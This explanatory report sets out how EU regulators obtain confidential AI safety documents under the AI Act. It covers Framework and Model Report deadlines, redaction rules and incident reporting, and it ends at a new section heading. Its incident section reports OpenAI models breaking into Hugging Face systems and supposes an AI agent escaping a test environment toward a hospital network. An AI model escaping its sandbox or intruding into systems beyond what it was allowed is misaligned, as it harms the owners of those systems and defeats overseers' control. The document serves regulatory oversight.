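# How EU regulators get access to confidential AI safety documents under the AI Act

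## The law, the authorities and the kinds of secrecy at stake

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. The Act applies to companies that place AI on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. It requires many of them to document how they tested their products, which dangers they found and what they did about them. Regulators rely on these documents to enforce the law. Much of the content is confidential, so the law also needs rules on who may obtain, read and pass on the documents.

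A developer that has signed the Code of Practice must send the AI Office a safety report on any powerful new model it plans to release. The Code is a voluntary 2025 document that developers can use to show that they meet the Act's duties, and the AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer must submit the report before release and update it as the risks change. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, puts the deadline slightly later, before or at release. The full report may describe which dangerous questions the model answered, which tricks got past its safeguards and how the company protects the model's files against theft, but the public will see at most a summary.

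Developers publish some related documents. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) released its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's safety practices align with the Code and with a Californian law. The framework describes the company's general approach, whereas a report on a single model gives much more detail about test results.

The rules for obtaining and sharing the report depend on which authority is asking, the date, and why the passage in question is secret. They determine whether the AI Office could have demanded the report if the developer had withheld it, and whether an official may send it to a colleague in Madrid or to an outside scientist.

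### Two tracks: models and systems

The Act regulates both general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. An AI system is the finished product, which usually combines a model with an interface, instructions and other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on GPT models. Thousands of systems from other companies may contain the same model, so a fault in the model can affect all of them, while a fault in a single system, such as a hiring tool, affects only that system.

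Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive competence to supervise general-purpose AI models, and the AI Office does the work. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*, an annotated copy of one of the Act's provisions, includes the legal definition under which every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. A model's provider is the company that develops it and markets it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content, and technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model.

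The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk, which are models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the four extra duties in Article 55(1) as testing the model for systemic risks, assessing and reducing those risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and securing the model against digital and physical intrusion. Most of the sensitive material on the model track comes from these four duties.

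Which authority supervises an AI system depends on what the system does and who made it. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists examples including software that sorts CVs, tools that score exams, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. A national market surveillance authority, the body in each country that checks whether products obey EU law, usually supervises AI systems.

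Since the 2026 amendment the AI Office has exclusive competence over two groups of systems. One consists of systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or the same corporate group. The other consists of systems that are, or that sit inside, a very large online platform or search engine, a class that the Commission designates under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The first group has exceptions, which stay with national authorities:

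- systems related to products under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices
- critical infrastructure
- systems that police forces, border agencies or financial institutions provide, so far as a special supervisor already covers them
- the administration of justice

The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), describes the critical-infrastructure exception as one for biometric systems. This looks like a mistake, because the exception refers to point 2 of the Act's Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure. Biometrics are in point 1.

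The AI Office and national authorities can be responsible for different parts of the same product line. If a developer sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a start-up builds a recruitment tool on the same model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. If a bank's staff use the developer's chatbot, the bank's national authority supervises that use, because the AI Office has authority over users of a system only within the provider's own corporate group. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also supervises those institutions' use of AI.

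Documents and questions can pass between the AI Office and national authorities. Under the Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories promise to give the AI Office their model documentation on request, including when the Office asks on behalf of a national authority. A national authority that has good reason to suspect a breach involving an AI system the Office supervises can also ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months. A developer therefore cannot assume that only the authority it deals with will be interested in its file.

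Several bodies without supervisory powers are also involved. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and the national authorities. The AI Board brings together representatives of the member states, and an Advisory Forum lets companies and civil society contribute their views. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at the Forum's second meeting, on 16 November, the AI Office presented an update on its enforcement work and a review of AI capabilities and incidents. An advisory role does not by itself settle whether any of these people may see a confidential report. The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, so it can learn of problems that a developer has not reported.

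The national side of this structure is weaker. The European Commission pointed out in its notice on the start of enforcement that results will depend on member states properly designating and funding their authorities. Legislators had already cited delays in setting up these authorities as one reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems.

### When the duties begin

Each track has its own timetable, and commentaries from before July 2026 give the wrong dates for high-risk systems.

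| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those models |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 to comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices |

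For a year, providers of models had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Any developer that sent the AI Office a safety report in the autumn of 2025 did so by choice, because the Office could neither order it to hand over documents nor fine it for refusing. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The procedural rules came on 10 August, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They cover the Commission's own evaluations of models and the proceedings that can end in a fine, including how it must protect confidential information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August.

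The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. If an inspector asked for a hiring tool's technical file in December 2026, the provider might not have one, and this would not breach the Act. Even after the duties take effect, they will cover a high-risk system already lawfully on the market only once its design changes significantly, although providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission wanted the start date to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but according to Cuatrecasas, the Council and the Parliament both insisted on fixed dates.

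### Why part of a safety document may be secret

A safety document can contain at least four kinds of confidential information, though developers tend to speak of them as one. Keeping each kind secret protects different people.

Trade secret law protects the developer, mainly against competitors. EU law defines a trade secret as information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The mix of data used to train a model could qualify, as could the design of a safety filter or the plans for an unreleased product. The developer owns the secret and may choose to disclose it.

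Keeping security-sensitive details secret protects the public. The Commission counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, offensive hacking and loss of control over AI among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. A report on a biological test might record which steps of a dangerous procedure the model explained correctly, and a report on safeguards might contain the exact wording that defeated them. Both would help an attacker. The regulator needs the same details, because it can hardly judge whether a test was hard enough without seeing the questions. But the details may not reach the regulator. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a set of recommendations from the research institute GovAI, finds that the current rules leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological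 risks and report them to the AI Office.

A safety file can contain personal data, such as a user's conversation in an incident report, the names of testers, or personal details in training examples. EU data protection law protects the people these data describe. Article 2(7) of the Act, in its 2026 wording, leaves that law in force, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as detecting bias. A developer and an authority that exchange a file each need a lawful ground for processing the personal data in it, whatever they agree about trade secrets.

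State secrets protect a country's security. They are the rarest of the four kinds of secret in a commercial developer's papers, but a company that tests a model with a defence agency may receive classified material, and the file on a policing system may reveal how the police work. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a member state to withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A contractor cannot make that decision on the state's behalf.

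A single paragraph of a document can fall under several of these kinds of secrecy at once. A description of how a developer stores its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is probably a trade secret, and it could also help someone steal them. If the developer agrees to its release, the trade-secret objection no longer applies, but the security risk remains.

### Consent, power and confidentiality

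Every exchange of such a document raises three legal questions: what the provider allows (consent), what the law lets the regulator demand whether or not the provider agrees (power), and what the regulator may do with the document once it has it (confidentiality). Much of the confusion about access under the AI Act comes from treating these questions as one.

In the opening case, the developer consented when it signed the Code. If it had not signed, it would have had to show in some other way that it met the duties in Article 55, which bind every provider of a model with systemic risk. Consent can also provide access that the law does not. In the Code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories acknowledge that working with outside experts and others may involve agreements to share information about risks, with "proportionate protection of sensitive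 information".

The Commission's power over models rests on three articles, set out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026). It can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. Martino Lena doubts that access alone is enough, because developers decide what "safe" means, which test result counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nothing compels them to disclose that these were choices. This limits any power to demand documents, since a regulator can obtain a full report and still not learn why testing ended when it did.

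Article 78, the Act's general confidentiality rule, applies once authorities have obtained information in carrying out their tasks, whether a developer volunteered it or the Commission required it. A trade secret does not lose its status because an official has read it. EU officials also owe professional secrecy under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and that duty continues after they leave office.

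The three interact, as the 2026 rules on AI systems show. When the AI Office sends a provider a "simple request" about a system the Office supervises, the provider can choose whether to answer. If it does, the law requires the information to be correct, and the provider can be fined for a misleading reply.

The Commission may also need a company's consent to use a document in a second case, even if it lawfully compelled the company to hand the document over. The Act allows information that the AI Office collects under these rules to be used only for the Act's purposes. For AI inside very large platforms, where the Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act, a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duty) adds that the Commission may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

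## The safety documents that developers of general-purpose models write and submit

The developer of a powerful model starts writing safety documents before training begins and continues for as long as the model stays on the market. The AI Act itself requires the developer to send only two of them without being asked: a notice that the model has reached the systemic-risk threshold, and a report on any serious incident. The developer must also keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office to request. The Framework and the Model Report, which contain the most detail about safety, are set out in the Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code agree to submit both without being asked.

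Most of the deadlines below come from *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). "Release" means the day the provider places the model on the EU market, and "downstream companies" are companies that build their own products on the model.

| Document | Contents | Who receives it | Deadline | Does the provider send it unprompted? | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
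| Threshold notice (Article 52) | Evidence that the model meets or will meet the test for systemic risk; any arguments against that classification | Commission | Two weeks after the model meets the test, or after the provider learns that it will | Yes | Article 52 sets no period |
| Technical documentation (Article 53, Annex XI) | Design, training, testing and evaluation results, with more detail for models with systemic risk | AI Office; national authorities | Complete at release, then up to date | No, only on request | 10 years from release, under the Code |
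| Model Documentation Form (Code) | A standard set of technical facts | AI Office; national authorities, through the AI Office; downstream companies | Complete at release | No for authorities; yes for downstream companies | Old versions until 10 years after release |
| Framework (Code) | How the company assesses and limits systemic risk | AI Office | Company approval within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release; access for the AI Office five business days after approval | Yes | The Code sets no separate period |
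| Model Report (Code) | Why the risks of one model are acceptable, with the evidence | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Yes | The Code sets no separate period |
| Serious-incident report (Article 55) | What happened, the harm, the model's part in it and the response | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | First report 2 to 15 days after the provider learns of the model's involvement | Yes | At least 5 years, under the Code |

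The European Commission says in its published FAQ that it expects companies that have not signed the Code to report proactively too. But neither Article 53 nor Article 55 mentions a Model Report or sets a date for one, so the Commission has a weaker basis for objecting if a non-signatory sends its safety analysis late.

### The notice that a model has reached the threshold

The European Commission's online copy of the amended *Article 52* says that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test for systemic risk, or after the provider learns that it will. A model normally meets the test by passing the computation threshold.

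A provider usually knows that a model will reach the computing threshold for notification before the model reaches it. Companies have to reserve computing power well before a large training run, and the European Commission expects them to estimate the run's total computation before it starts. The notice can therefore be due before there is a model to test. Even a short notice is commercially sensitive then, because the regulator learns from it about a product that competitors may not know is coming.

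The notice must contain enough information to show that the model meets the test. Providers can choose how to calculate the computation, and the Commission's guidelines offer one method based on the model's architecture and another based on the hardware. The total includes computation used to generate synthetic data (training material that software produced) unless that data is publicly accessible. It excludes computation used to train the model that generated the data.

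A provider can use the notice to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, for example by presenting evidence that it is less capable than the most advanced models. Good safeguards will generally not support this argument, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that the risk is absent. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the test and lapse only if the Commission accepts the argument, so a provider that contests the classification still has to prepare the other documents in the meantime.

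If a provider does not notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, the Commission can designate the model as such after learning of it. The Commission must also publish a list of these models while protecting trade secrets.

The number of notices and reports depends on what counts as one model. The Commission treats all versions that the same provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as a single model. A company that launches an improved version under a new name might therefore only have to send the AI Office an update to an existing report. If the original model was on the market before August 2025, the new version may also benefit from the later deadline for older models. The Commission concedes that telling whether a release is a new model can require unpublished details of the training process, so an outsider who sees a launch often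 cannot tell which documents the company had to submit.

### Technical documentation and the Model Documentation Form

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the amended Article 53, which requires the technical documentation to cover the training and testing process and the results of the model's evaluation. The documentation is meant to give information to the AI Office and national authorities "upon request", so a provider can comply fully without any official reading it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt if they publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model poses systemic risk.

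Annex XI lists the minimum contents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, an online copy, the level of detail may vary with the model's size and risk profile. DATUREX's *Annex XI*, another copy, lists the items in the general description:

- the model's intended tasks, and the kinds of system that can include it
- the acceptable use policies
- the release date and methods of distribution
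- the architecture and number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model)
- the modality, such as text or images, and the format of inputs and outputs
- the licence

The annex also requires information about how the provider built the model, including its known or estimated energy consumption. A separate part applies only to models with systemic risk. Under the Code, signatories meet that part by keeping detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards and, as far as they know, how it fits into AI systems. They must keep these descriptions for at least ten years after the model's release.

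The Model Documentation Form collects the basic facts about a model in one place, though signatories can record them in another format. For each item, the form specifies whether the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies may receive it, often at different levels of precision. If a model has 73 billion parameters, the AI Office can see that figure, while national authorities and downstream companies see only that the number lies between 50 and 100 billion. For the amount of computation used in training, the AI Office can get a figure such as 2.4 × 10^25 operations, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude and downstream companies get nothing.

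The form is also short, recommending about 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for the main design choices. Answers of that length can describe what kind of model it is, but they hardly give enough detail to check a claim that the model is safe.

Downstream companies receive their part of the form without having to ask. If they request more information because they need it to understand the model's limits or comply with the Act, the provider must normally answer within 14 days, though it may still protect its trade secrets. Each request from an authority must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items that are strictly necessary at the time.

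Signatories must keep old versions of this documentation until ten years after the model's release. The deadline is the same however recent the version is, so a provider may delete a version a year after replacing it if the replacement comes nine years after release. An investigator looking into a long-lived model could therefore have less time to obtain later versions once they are replaced.

Under the Code, signatories must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment, and of why they chose any particular method they rely on to comply. This partly answers Martino Lena's complaint that developers need not reveal the choices behind their safety claims. But the AI Office gets these records only if it asks, and the company can wait until then to compile them. Records compiled that late may make a decision look more orderly than it was.

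### The Framework

The Framework describes how a company manages systemic risk across its models. It must explain when during development the company runs quick tests, for example each time training reaches a set amount of computation. It must also define risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. Each risk with tiers must have at least one tier above the level the model has reached. The Framework also describes the safeguards the company would need at each tier and how the company decides whether the risk is acceptable.

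The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must give its assumptions. Competitors would value this forecast of the company's progress.

The Framework must also describe whether, and how, governments and other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model, and show who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that the company must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

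A signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks of sending the threshold notice and at least two weeks before release. Confirming it means getting the approvals that the company's own rules require. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework. The same applies to every update, which must include a log of what changed and why.

At least once a year after release, the company must assess whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The assessment must cover any lapses and the reasons for them. It could be the most revealing document, but the Code's rule on access mentions only the Framework and its updates. The AI Office may therefore have to ask for the company's account of a lapse, unless the lapse leads to an update that describes it.

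### What the Model Report must justify

The Model Report applies the Framework to a specific model and explains why the company decided to release it. Signatories must write the report before release and give the AI Office access to it by the time of release, which is why commentaries give slightly different deadlines.

The report centres on a detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The company must state how much safety margin it left for error, for instance in case its tests missed some of the model's abilities. It must also name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The AI Office can later check whether any of these conditions has occurred, in which case the company has to update the report.

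The risk analysis shows how the company reached its conclusion, including how it identified risks, what it assumed about how people would use the model, and how likely and severe it thinks each harm is. The company must compare the risk when its safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out as much of the model's ability as they can. A large gap would show that safety depends heavily on the safeguards.

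The report must include all evaluation results that help to understand these risks. For a test of biological knowledge, for example, it should state which tasks the model attempted, how the company scored them and, if applicable, how the model compared with humans. It should also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for a company to show only reassuring answers, although five samples reveal little about a test with thousands of questions. The AI Office can ask for more. If the record of how a model worked through a particular task would materially change how the results are understood, the company must include it.

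The company must describe each safeguard it has in place, how well that safeguard withstands attack and what its limits are. It must also say which attackers it aims to keep away from the model's weights and how it does so.

The report also contains commercial plans that would presumably interest rivals. It must outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. If the company has found a new architecture or training technique that materially changes the risk landscape, the AI Office needs enough information to understand it.

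#### The part of outside evaluators

The Code also requires independent outside experts to evaluate the model, with two exceptions. A company can skip them if it cannot find anyone qualified despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. It can also skip them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older model that already counts as safe. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk) and have no known differences likely to increase the risk.

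The Model Report must explain why the company chose its evaluators, or why it used none, and whether their input affected the decision to proceed. It must include any available reports from them, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. The evaluators keep control over publication of their findings. The company must also describe the access and resources it gave them, or arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly. Direct reporting seems preferable, because an evaluator who had too little time or access has no reason to understate the problem.

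Smaller companies may give less detail in the report. A company can write one report for several models if it cannot explain its work on one model without referring to the others.

### Redactions, updates and late delivery

A company must give the AI Office its Model Report without redactions, except where national security laws that bind the company require them. The European Commission's text does not limit this exception to the laws of EU countries, so an American company could presumably rely on American law. Under the Code, a company may not black out a passage because it contains a trade secret or because an attacker could misuse it.

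The rules differ slightly for the other documents. The Code requires unredacted access to the Framework and states no exception for national security. It allows redactions in incident reports where other EU law requires them, which could include removing a victim's personal data.

A ban on redaction applies only to what a company has written down. The Code calls for only a "high-level" description of the architecture and of future plans, so the company can leave out a great deal without redacting anything. It has less freedom with test results, because the Code calls for all the relevant ones. To get the detailed architecture, the AI Office has to request the separate technical records.

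Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification. This could be a new capability, a change in how people use the model or a serious incident. If the company itself changes the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and the update before it offers the changed version. In other cases it has a "reasonable" time to complete the update. It then has five business days from internal approval to give the AI Office access, so it largely controls when the five days start.

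For its most capable models, a signatory must also provide an updated report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk.

The Code allows a signatory to deliver the Model Report or an update up to 15 business days late, so that paperwork does not hold up a release, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification for going ahead and any information about material changes in the risk landscape, but it can leave out the evaluation results, the samples, the description of safeguards and the outside experts' reports. For up to three weeks, the AI Office may therefore have the company's reasons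 for thinking the model is safe but little evidence to check them against.

The company still has to complete its full risk assessment before release, even if it delivers the report late.

### What the public gets

Under the Code, signatories publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. A signatory may leave out sensitive commercial information and material whose publication would make safeguards less effective. It cannot redact the AI Office's version for either reason.

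The duty to publish is fairly weak. The Code sets no deadline, and the company judges first whether publication is necessary. It need not publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe or safer model, or a summary of the Framework if all its models qualify as such. Readers of a summary usually cannot tell whether a missing test result would have helped an attacker or merely embarrassed the company, but the AI Office can compare the summary with the full document.

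Regulators can also get safety information from outside researchers. Signatories to the Code commit to giving suitable independent evaluators free access to their models after release. If an evaluator follows the company's disclosure procedure, the company may not delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after it learns of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

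The Act separately requires developers to publish a summary of training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* confirms that this duty applies to open-source models too. The summary can show what kinds of material went into a model, but it is not a safety report. The Code also encourages, but does not require, companies to publish parts of their technical documentation.

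### A calendar for a release on 1 March 2027

Suppose a signatory plans to release its first model with systemic risk on Monday 1 March 2027. On Monday 5 October 2026, before the main training run, it calculates that the model will pass the threshold. It takes all the time the rules allow at every step. In the calendar, business days are Monday to Friday, with no public holidays.

| Step | Normal delivery | With the full permitted delay |
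|---|---|---|
| Threshold notice to the Commission | 19 October 2026 | 19 October 2026 |
| Company confirms its Framework | 16 November 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| AI Office gets access to the Framework | 23 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
| Technical documentation and form complete | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Interim Model Report | Not needed | 1 March 2027 |
| Full Model Report | 1 March 2027 | 22 March 2027 |
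| First six-monthly update, if the model still qualifies | 1 September 2027 | 22 September 2027 |
| First yearly assessment of the Framework | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 |
| Ten-year period for technical records ends | 1 March 2037 | 1 March 2037 |

Two of these dates depend on interpretation. The Code requires the interim report "without delay", which most naturally means on the day of release. It also does not specify exactly when the six months begin, so in the calendar they run from delivery of the full report.

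The Framework deadline can shift. If the company's early estimate had been wrong and it had learned only on 1 February 2027 that the model would pass the threshold, its notice would be due by 15 February. It would also have to confirm the Framework by that day, because that is two weeks before release. The AI Office might then get access on 22 February, a week before release.

Even under the normal deadline, the AI Office may receive the Model Report on the day the model goes on sale. The deadlines do not give it time to review the evidence before release, and the Code does not require its approval for release. A company that wants questions answered before launch has to share drafts earlier. The European Commission encourages such informal cooperation during training.

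### Reports of serious incidents

Under Article 55, reports of serious incidents must reach the AI Office "without undue delay" and include possible corrective measures. The Code turns this into deadlines that depend on the harm. They start when the company learns that its model was involved, or suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
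|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report must cover the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement and the company's response. It must also include any action the company recommends that the authorities take. A full analysis of the cause can follow. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must note any missing facts in its reports.

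Suppose the company in the calendar learns on Monday 5 April 2027 that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Its first report is due on Saturday 10 April, because weekends count toward this deadline under the Code. If the incident is still unresolved, an update is due by 8 May. If the company resolves it on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July. The company must keep its records for at least five years from the incident or from the date of each document, whichever is later.

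According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for serious incident reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies less reluctant to report before they know whether they were at fault.

#### Why the duty may catch some incidents only by luck

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required OpenAI to report the July 2026 incident in which its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also argue that future incidents may fall outside this requirement. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which covers a separate incident, describes two gaps that could allow this.

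One gap in the rules is that no reporting deadline clearly applies when a model does something nobody intended but causes no concrete damage. For example, an AI agent might escape from a test environment, and the company might stop it just before it enters a hospital's network. The fault in the model could be the same as in a successful attack, and the regulator would have just as much reason to want to know about it. Yet whether the company must file an incident report could depend on how quickly someone noticed the escape.

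The other gap concerns unreleased models, since TNW points out that Article 55 duties apply once a provider places a model on the market. OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that agents built on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument that it did not have to report the breach, although how far the Act covers unreleased models is open to dispute.

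The Code narrows the first gap a little by treating near misses as a possible reason to update the Model Report, so the AI Office could learn of the hospital case that way. But the company has to update the report only if the near miss materially undermines its case for the model's safety, and it has no fixed deadline for writing the update. The deadline for incident reports has a similar weakness because it starts to run only when the company knows or suspects that its model was involved, and a company with poor monitoring may find out late or never.

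The argument about luck therefore seems largely right. The deadlines suit accidents with visible victims, but much of what a regulator wants to know about advanced models comes from failures that cause no harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent investigation after a report arrives. Without one, the AI Office starts from the company's own account of what went wrong. For incidents that companies do not have to report, it has to rely on voluntary reports, whistleblowers, the press or its own questions, such as those Uuk reports the Commission was putting to OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026.

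## What regulators can read because the developer agrees

A company that signs the Code of Practice agrees in advance to send the AI Office its Framework and Model Reports. Companies can also agree to share information case by case, for example by answering officials' questions in a meeting, briefing them on an upcoming product or letting them try a model early.

The developer's consent matters most before a model reaches the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point from the Act, except for testing in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A few duties start earlier, such as the threshold notice, but officials who want an unreleased model's test results will often need the company to agree to share them.

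### What a company gains and gives up by signing

A company signs by emailing the AI Office a form signed by someone senior enough to bind it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, there is no deadline, and a signatory can withdraw at any time.

In return, the company gets an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. The law firm Orrick's comparison of two versions of the Commission's guidelines, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), indicates that this promise was new in the final version. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The Commission also said it would not necessarily treat a company as having broken its commitments if,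 at the start, it needed time to put some measures in place, such as those on cybersecurity.

A company that signs the Code of Practice gives up much of its control over what officials see and when, because it must deliver its Framework and Model Reports unredacted and on the Code's timetable. It also gives officials a detailed standard to hold it to. If a signatory skips outside evaluators without meeting one of the Code's exceptions, the AI Office can cite its commitment to use them, whereas a company that never signed can argue that Article 55 leaves it free to choose another method.

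The Code is voluntary, so a company that breaks a commitment in it does not automatically breach the Act, though it would presumably have to show in some other way that it complied with the Act on that point. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories can decide whether to sign each new version. A company that withdrew would still have to meet its duties under Articles 53 and 55, and the AI Office would presumably keep the reports it already had.

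### A full signatory, xAI and Meta

The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It names xAI separately because xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign.

| | Full signatory, such as Anthropic | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and copyright policy (Article 53) | Can rely on the Code | Must show compliance by other adequate means | Must show compliance by other adequate means |
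| Duties for models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Can rely on the Code | Can rely on the Code | Must show compliance by other adequate means |
| Framework and Model Report | Has promised both | Has promised both | Has promised neither |
| Explanation of its own methods | Not needed where it follows the Code | Needed for transparency and copyright | Needed for every duty that applies |

xAI accepted the chapter that calls for the most sensitive documents. The AI Office should therefore receive the results of xAI's tests for dangerous abilities without asking. On how xAI documents its models and respects copyright, officials have to judge whatever alternative the company presents.

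Meta still has to tell the AI Office which measures it has taken and how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares a company's own measures with those in the Code. If Meta tested a model for biological risks using only its own staff, for example, the analysis would need to explain why that was as good as using outside evaluators. Meta may therefore end up organising its report around the Code even without signing it. The Commission's page of guidelines for providers lists such reports among the documents companies should submit.

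The Commission also warns that companies that haven't signed the Code may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they do. So refusing to sign probably delays disclosure more than it prevents it, though it does let a company wait for each request and answer only that.

Companies can refuse to sign the code of practice. Meta did, and its products did not become illegal as a result. But the prospect of extra requests puts some pressure on a company to consent. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, which overstates that pressure.

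### Talks with the AI Office

Under Article 92 of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it requests access to a model. The AI Office can use these talks to learn more about the company's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risk and its other procedures for reducing that risk. Article 91 allows similar talks before a request for documents, and Article 93 allows them before a corrective measure. If, during the Article 93 talks, a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding.

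Article 92 does not oblige the provider to take part in the dialogue. A provider that declines loses a chance to explain itself before the AI Office decides whether to make a formal request.

The AI Office was holding less formal talks with providers before it had any enforcement powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that since August 2025 the AI Office has received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and planned to continue or intensify them after August 2026, using formal powers where the talks are not enough.

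Such a meeting is useful to officials largely because they learn what information exists. If an engineer mentions that the company tested its safeguards in three rounds and changed the method after the second, officials know to ask about the first two rounds, even if the Model Report describes only the last. If the company does not volunteer those results, or sends too little, the AI Office can demand them.

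The AI Office still makes formal requests as well as holding talks. Within weeks of gaining its powers, it sent requests for information to more than 30 providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU in 2026

Two companies with powerful hacking models responded quite differently to the EU in spring 2026, when the Commission could not yet enforce requests for model access.

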